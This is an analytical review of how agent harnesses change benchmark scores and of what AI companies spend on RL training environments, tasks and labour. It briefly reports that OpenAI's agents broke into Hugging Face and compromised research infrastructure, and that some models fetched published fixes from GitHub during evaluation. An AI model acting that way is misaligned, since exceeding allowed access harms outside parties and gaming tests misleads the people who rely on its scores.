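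Changing the harness also has large effects on newer models' scores. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to DSH raised its score by 11.0 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Two changes of model within a fixed harness changed the score by 5.1 and 6.0 points. Timeouts explain only a small part of HY4's gain, since 8.6 points remained after excluding runs that timed out. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of 456 tests in Codex and 22% in Claude Code. Each agent had only one attempt per test, but a 12-point gap on that many tests is unlikely to be due to chance.

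### Evidence for small effects

METR compared the harnesses by time horizon, which is roughly how long a task takes a human when an agent completes it half the time. It resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's own harness, but isn't statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

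A test like this could miss a moderate difference. The baselines for the commercial harnesses were also strong, since METR's preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. The result may still surprise readers who expect years of product development to raise the score, though people mostly use those products interactively.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each:

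| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 to 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | about 840,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1 to 1.5 million |

Pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between harnesses and by 4 to 10 points between models. With only 50 tasks, nearly all of the differences between harnesses could be due to chance. The paper's failure counts imply that some pass rates were slightly lower than reported, which would make the largest gap between harnesses 10 points instead of 8. Goose and OpenHands-SDK were also limited to 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit.

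Much of the fortyfold difference in tokens may come from the way Goose counts them. Goose's figure works out at about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 700 per turn, which seems too few for a harness that has to send its instructions and the conversation so far with every call. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which report tokens in the same way, differ in token use by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

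Neither study measured how much the scores would have changed if the same harness had been run again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) did. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and reran every model in at least one harness. Rerunning a model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

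Four of the models also attempted 445 of the other tasks. Averaged over those models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2, although the two harnesses are very different. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have looked statistically significant from that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and was not significant.

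Liu and Han found larger effects for some pairings of model and harness. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, over two runs in each. On the larger set, it scored less than 2 points higher in OpenCode. The best harness for one model or set of tasks may therefore be no better, or worse, for another.

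These results also allow a rough test of the Binding Constraint Thesis. Four of the seven models are fairly close in ability, averaging between 19 and 24 passes on the 45 hard tasks. Among these four, the model accounts for about 57% of the variance in scores and the harness for about 2%, with the rest due to chance and the interaction between model and harness. By the criterion that Zhang and colleagues set, this counts against the thesis, though 45 tasks and four models are too few to settle it.

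Costs differed more across harnesses than pass rates did, but again not for every model. The most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Even with its short instructions, mini-SWE-agent can use the most tokens, because a model may take more steps in it and each extra step resends a longer history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code.

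### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a shared harness and in its developer's own. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, scores spanned 45 points across models and 9 across harnesses. But the models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a large gap between them was to be expected. Zhang and colleagues instead chose models that were nearly tied.

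Starace's scores on the harder questions can support either conclusion, depending on which models and runs one includes:

| Models included | Broken runs | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Counted as wrong | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| All five | Removed | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 | Counted as wrong | 61% | 27% | 13% |
| Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 | Removed | 5% | 62% | 33% |

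The shares are rounded, and the interaction includes random variation. Excluding two weaker models and the broken runs raised the harness's share of the variance from 4% in the first row to 62% in the last, without any new experiment. The last row also depends on including ReAct, which has different tools. Without ReAct, the variance due to the harness in that row falls from 47 squared points to 5.

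A statement such as "the harness explains 60% of the variance" means little without a list of the models and harnesses compared. The difference in points is easier to use, because a 5-point gain from a better harness is worth the same to a developer whether the available models are 2 points apart or 40.

Weak baselines also make harnesses look more important. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Comparing it with other harnesses before completing the connection would have measured the quality of the connection. The three harnesses in Liu and Han's own study are widely used, finished products, which may be why they usually scored about the same.

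An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that agents often score lower in a weaker harness because they fail to give an answer. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On two of the four kinds of task, they also recorded how often the agent gave any answer. For a given model, that rate differed between harnesses by as much as 54 percentage points. On the questions that a model answered in every harness, its average scores differed between harnesses by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases.

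Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of time in 50 of its 96 attempts at clinical calculations in ZeroClaw, but it usually finished in Codex and Claude Code. A harness that gets an agent to finish and submit can therefore raise the agent's score a lot without improving its answers. Once most attempts end with an answer, further improvements to the harness have less room to raise the score.

Unequal limits and tools can produce the same kind of gap. Liu and Han traced Qwen3.8-27B's poor result in OpenCode mainly to a cap on reply length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply hits the cap, but OpenCode doesn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the cap failed. A larger cap raised passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146. That improvement falls just short of statistical significance, so the cap may not be the whole explanation.

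Web access is a more serious problem. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. In a study that leaves the network open, a harness with a good web tool could score higher because it makes the fix easier to find.

Developers can also tune a harness to a benchmark. This may explain part of LangChain's 13.7-point gain and the 7.3-point gain from Agentic Harness Engineering, both of which Zhang and colleagues list as evidence.

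A model may also be better suited to the harness it was trained in. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company can train its model inside its own product and then adjust the product to the model, so that each improves the other. GPT-6 Astra's lead in Codex would fit this explanation. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on attempts from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

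A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares developers' harnesses with a standard agent in Inspect on 570 cases. A DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's harness, DSH, while a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in its developer's harness, ZCode. DSH also raised HY4's *DeltaScience* score by 11 points, although HY4 isn't a DeepSeek model. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, and no higher on the hard tasks.

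The harness's effect also depends on the task. In *A²E* (2026), harnesses had similar success rates on DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions, although their token use varied nearly tenfold. Their success rates differed much more on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the harness mattered most for finding facts in long patient records, where it accounted for 25% of the variance, or 40% with the interaction. Those records don't fit into a single context window, so the agent depends heavily on what the harness keeps.

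### One harness for every model, or the best for each

An evaluator comparing models has to choose which harness each one gets. Different choices can produce different winners without any of the results being wrong, because they measure different things. In the invented case, model B wins by 6 points if both models use harness 1, and model A wins by 6 if both use harness 2. If each model uses the harness that suits it better, A wins by 60 to 56. Averaged over both harnesses, they tie.

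A fixed-harness comparison measures how well each model works in one particular harness. It gives every model the same tools, limits and instructions, so the gap between two models can't come from one of them having a better harness. This is the right test for a company that has already chosen its harness and needs to pick a model. But the gap still depends partly on how well each model suits that harness. A model may lose because the harness uses an unfamiliar format for tool calls, and a different fixed harness might reverse the result. Even a very simple harness such as mini-SWE-agent can affect the results. It can't shorten the history, and in one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts ended because the history no longer fitted in the context window.

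A best-harness comparison runs each model in several harnesses and keeps its highest score. Gundlach and colleagues recommend this for estimating the most that an AI system can do. It is harder to do fairly, because if one developer tries twenty harnesses and another tries two, part of the gap between their scores comes from the extra searching. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. With five equally good harnesses whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the inflation averages about 2.3 points. Evaluators can avoid this inflation by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and computing the final score on another.

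The evaluator also has to decide whether cost counts. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that Liu and Han couldn't distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With a fixed budget, OpenCode is the better choice for this model, even though its score was lower.

The two methods matter most when rankings change from one harness to another, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In Starace's results for the harder questions, with the broken runs removed, a different model scored highest in each harness: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus 4.7 in the three-role harness and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the plan-first one. However, the margins of error at the top overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when they moved between two harnesses on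 GAIA, close to the 50% expected by chance, but that the order was mostly stable on SciCode. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports reversals within single benchmarks. By contrast, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026), covering 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which changing the harness made absolute scores hard to predict but left the order of the agents stable.

Models whose scores are far apart will probably keep their order in most competent harnesses. For models within a few points of each other, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and settings. Liu and Han would run each combination twice, for a total of eight runs. The number of tasks matters as much as the design. They estimate that one run in each of two harnesses on 445 tasks detects a true difference of 5 points about four times in five. With 45 tasks,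 the same comparison would miss a 13-point difference about half the time.

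## Where the effort and money go

Harnesses, sandboxes and verifiers can each change a score by several points, but no AI company appears to have published how it divides its staff time or budget among environments, verifiers, harnesses, evaluation, model training and prompts. Most of the public evidence is about prices, with a few partial records of what researchers and their agents work on.

### Partial records of effort

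OpenAI has come closest to publishing time records. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, includes a tally of its researchers' contributions in workweeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to Safety & Alignment grew by 77% from January through September, the largest absolute rise among the research areas OpenAI tracked. OpenAI connects the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It describes the tally as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of hours. The tally is also grouped by research area rather than by part of an agent system. Building a sandbox for safety tests presumably counts toward the safety total, so the tally can't show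 how much work goes into sandboxes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the tokens of researchers' coding agents by type of work. Epoch AI drew up the categories because O*NET, a standard database of occupations, is too vague for this purpose, with tasks for computer scientists such as "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's categories cover six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026, the largest category of agent work was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

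These figures describe what agents wrote, which may differ a lot from how people spent their time. The phases also combine work that a breakdown would need to separate. "Build" covers both code and data sets, and "run" covers both training and evaluation.

A survey could ask people directly. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how they divided their working time, but it didn't have the capacity to analyse the answers. The answers may not be very reliable either, since by far the most common fault in the data was shares of time that added up to at least 150%. People who can't divide their week into broad activities would probably find it even harder to separate work on verifiers from work on environments.

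Machine costs are easier to record than labour, and the shares for grading at Xiaomi and for sandboxes at Amazon were fairly small. But those shares leave out the people who write the graders and keep the sandboxes running. The size of a harness's code is no better a measure of labour, particularly when agents write some of it.

### Prices and contracts

Barber and Denain asked their 18 interviewees what environments and tasks cost. Some of their figures come from only one or two people, and they took the price of a website copy from Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The prices in early 2026 were:

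| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in one account, often over $1 million a quarter in another |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

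A $400,000 contract would therefore buy between 200 and 2,000 tasks, if it covered nothing else. The price of a copied product looks less extreme when spread over many tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website copy adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies buy website copies once and reuse them for later models, which lowers the cost per task further. They also report that OpenAI bought hundreds of copies to train its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, those would total between $4 million and $20 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

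Some suppliers now also pay for the data they use to build environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion over 12 months on other companies' internal records, such as operating procedures, project histories and customer data. It will use them to build environments that resemble real businesses. Companies can earn more than $100,000 for a basic partnership and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. At an average of $500,000 each, the money would cover 2,000 companies. The plan dates from October 2026 and reflects what micro1 expects its customers to want. Most of the spending is still to come.

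### A billion dollars beside the compute bill

The best-known total comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026, about $19 billion. One billion dollars would be about 5% of that, but Anthropic is a smaller company than OpenAI.

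*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If spending grew steadily at the fourfold annual rate, it totaled about $26 billion over the four quarters to September 2026. A billion dollars for environments would be about 4% of that total. It would be a larger share of research spending, because the $26 billion isn't limited to research. The actual environment budget may also have been well above or below the amount Anthropic discussed.

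Data suppliers' revenue is another rough indication of spending. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion, and Scale AI's at more than $1.4 billion in 2024. These figures include every kind of human-made training data, so they can't be added up to get a total for environments.

Investors expect the market to grow. Mercor, which supplies experts to write tasks and verifiers, bought a startup that had copied hundreds of business applications (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October. The same week, Bespoke Labs, another environment builder, announced $40 million in funding (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Valuations reflect hopes about future sales, though, and Mercor sells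 much more than environments.

### Mechanize's $2,400

A task's price is only part of its cost, since the model also has to attempt it many times. In August 2025, three people at Mechanize, a startup that sells training tasks, estimated the rest. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculate the computing cost of one task in three steps:

1. One attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50
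2. One training run: $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480
3. Lifetime of the task: $480 × 5 runs = $2,400

The $15 is what xAI charged customers per million tokens of output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the true cost of the computing, because a company that uses its GPUs for training can't sell their output. The group of 64 attempts comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1. The five runs are an assumption, meant to cover both research and production. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. Training tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480, which matches their claim that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient.

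They argue that data and compute complement each other, so underspending on one wastes the other. If a company spends $2,400 on compute for a task, saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense. They predicted that within about a year, AI companies would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

The argument depends heavily on the computing cost. Suppose a company can buy a weak task for $100 or a good one for $1,000, and the benefits of separate tasks simply add up. The good task is worth buying if its benefit exceeds the weak one's by at least the ratio of the total costs:

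| Computing cost per task | Total with the $100 task | Total with the $1,000 task | Required ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 (Mechanize) | $2,500 | $3,400 | 1.4 |
| $800 (a third of that) | $900 | $1,800 | 2.0 |
| $150 (based on Xiaomi's run) | $250 | $1,150 | 4.6 |

The second row reflects an objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in the comments on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He points out that the prices customers pay include a markup over the cost of computing, which can easily be a factor of 3. The third row uses Xiaomi's 2026 figures of about 130,000 tokens per attempt and 16 attempts per task, with the $15 price and five runs unchanged. Other companies may train differently, and their longest tasks may well reach 500,000 tokens. But for training like Xiaomi's, Mechanize's estimate is too high by a factor of about 15, and a $1,000 task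 has to be far better than a $100 one to justify its price.

Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated average spending per environment within a year by perhaps ten times or more. One reason was that companies also train on many small tasks. Another was that they can't increase spending on environments as quickly as spending on compute, so he expected environments to cost about a tenth as much as the compute for reinforcement learning.

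The interviews from early 2026 offer a partial test, about halfway through the year the prediction covered. Prices were $200 to $2,000 per task, approaching Mechanize's figure only at the top of the range. But these prices are only for tasks that companies buy. If a company buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each and generates another 800,000 at $1 each, the average cost is about $13. Mechanize could then claim to be right about the purchased tasks and Greenblatt about the average.

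### The case for cheap tasks

At $200 to $2,000 per task, the 807,693 tasks that Chen and colleagues built from pull requests would have cost about $160 million to $1.6 billion. An automatic pipeline produces them for the cost of computing and a small team of engineers. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading companies also use such pipelines. They note that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

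Cheap tasks also make sense for a developer that trains on each task only briefly. According to Kourabi and Patel, Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much compute for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, as for initial training. Such a team loses less when a task turns out to be useless. An expensive task is also a poor investment if models outgrow it quickly. Mechanize assumes that they don't in its figure of five runs per task.

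However, generated tasks often have weaker verifiers. The balance probably depends on the type of work. A pipeline can reuse software projects' existing tests, but tasks in accounting or medicine need someone who knows what good work looks like, and the main suppliers charge for access to such people. Even in coding, source material can be scarce. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct startups just to get another private code repository to build tasks from.

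Mechanize has an interest in persuading AI companies to buy fewer, more expensive tasks, so it makes sense to check its inputs, as Greenblatt did. But its point about wasted compute still holds wherever the compute per task is high.

### Who does the work

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". A researcher described having to motivate contractors, make sure they weren't just using language models, and confirm that someone had really verified the tasks. Another founder said the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality.

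Much of this labour happens outside the AI companies. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment startups in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the scoring. These experts usually work on contracts of at least three months. One founder valued field knowledge and prompting skill above machine learning expertise in people who write tasks.

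The large buyers purchase environments and data in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make environments interchangeable and cheaper, and that it requires most of these companies to use particular sandbox frameworks. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, research teams do their own buying.

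AI companies are also moving some of the work in-house. A founder told Barber and Denain that this had recently increased substantially. Working in-house saves the supplier's margin, keeps training priorities secret and uses staff expertise, especially for tasks about AI research. OpenAI is building its own human data team, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" since its launch. As this continues, supplier contracts will account for a smaller share of total spending, because in-house work is paid for through salaries.

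There is much less evidence about labour on harnesses and evaluation, apart from Kapoor and colleagues' estimate that setting up one benchmark takes up to a person-week. Greenblatt guesses that engineers need a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments, but he is very uncertain. Neither figure covers the total time a company spends on this work.

Training can depend heavily on a component that takes up a small share of the budget. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI reports that compute use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

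### Work that agents have taken over

Agents do a growing share of the engineering. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use rose from just over $600 a day then to $2,400 in October (the match with Mechanize's figure is a coincidence). At the 90th percentile it reached $23,000. These dollar figures measure spending, and EconoTimes notes that they can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the harness changes.

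OpenAI's success rates give a better idea of what the agents can do. They are the company's own estimates of how often agents finish a task without human intervention:

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October) |
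| Writing code for running and serving models | not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in ability alone. It could even understate the improvement if researchers now assign harder tasks.

The clearest sign that agents have replaced human help is the falling demand for infrastructure support at OpenAI. Several teams there have held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions and works on improving its systems instead. Posts in one of the main support channels have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions.

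None of these categories isolates work on environments, verifiers or harnesses. Agents have automated parts of this work by building tasks from pull requests and editing harnesses, but checking the results was the weak point in both cases. Automation may therefore increase the share of human effort that goes into quality control. OpenAI expects a similar shift in research generally, with people spending more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

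### A jump, or part of the trend?

In 2025, people argued to Greenblatt that better environments might produce a sudden jump in models' ability. They said AI companies had greatly increased the compute for reinforcement learning but trained models in low-quality environments, so progress would speed up once the companies obtained good ones.

Greenblatt replied that better environments were already part of the trend. He expected that they had driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 and would continue to do so. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each feel like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and that progress would slow without new ones. If companies shift effort to environments, they also take it away from other projects that were probably almost as valuable.

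A commenter objected that this resembles the argument that markets have already priced everything in. That argument is less convincing when companies lack the people to test all their ideas, because good opportunities may then go unused for a while. The quality control problems Barber and Denain found give this objection some support. But the same shortage makes a sudden jump less likely, since companies can't quickly buy a large supply of good environments even if they have the money.

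Suppliers say that environments are now the bottleneck to progress. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said so when announcing the Deeptune purchase, and Bespoke Labs is betting that better training environments will matter more than bigger models. Both companies benefit if customers believe this. Even if they are right, the bottleneck could ease gradually, and progress would then look like a continuation of the existing trend.

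Kourabi and Patel offer evidence that reinforcement learning was already important before 2026. They report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from later stages of training. This fits Greenblatt's view that the trend already included such improvements. But their evidence doesn't show how much of the gain came from better environments rather than more compute.

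A jump could also come from agents that build good environments for themselves. Greenblatt guessed that this would require at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in perhaps three years. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, still well short of that level, but the rate had nearly tripled in seven months. Greenblatt expected agents to take over gradually, and their growing use at OpenAI is consistent with that so far.

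Faster progress wouldn't settle the dispute by itself. METR (2026) similarly argues that AI's contribution to AI research is hard to infer from faster growth in capabilities without estimating what else contributed. Compute is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic's spending on it has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A direct test would be to train the same model twice with equal compute, once on environments from 2025 and once on those from 2026. In the nearest published comparison, by Wu and colleagues, tasks adapted to the model did only slightly better than the best fixed recipe. That result is closer to steady improvement than to a jump, but such a small experiment is weak evidence of what a billion dollars' worth of environments would do.
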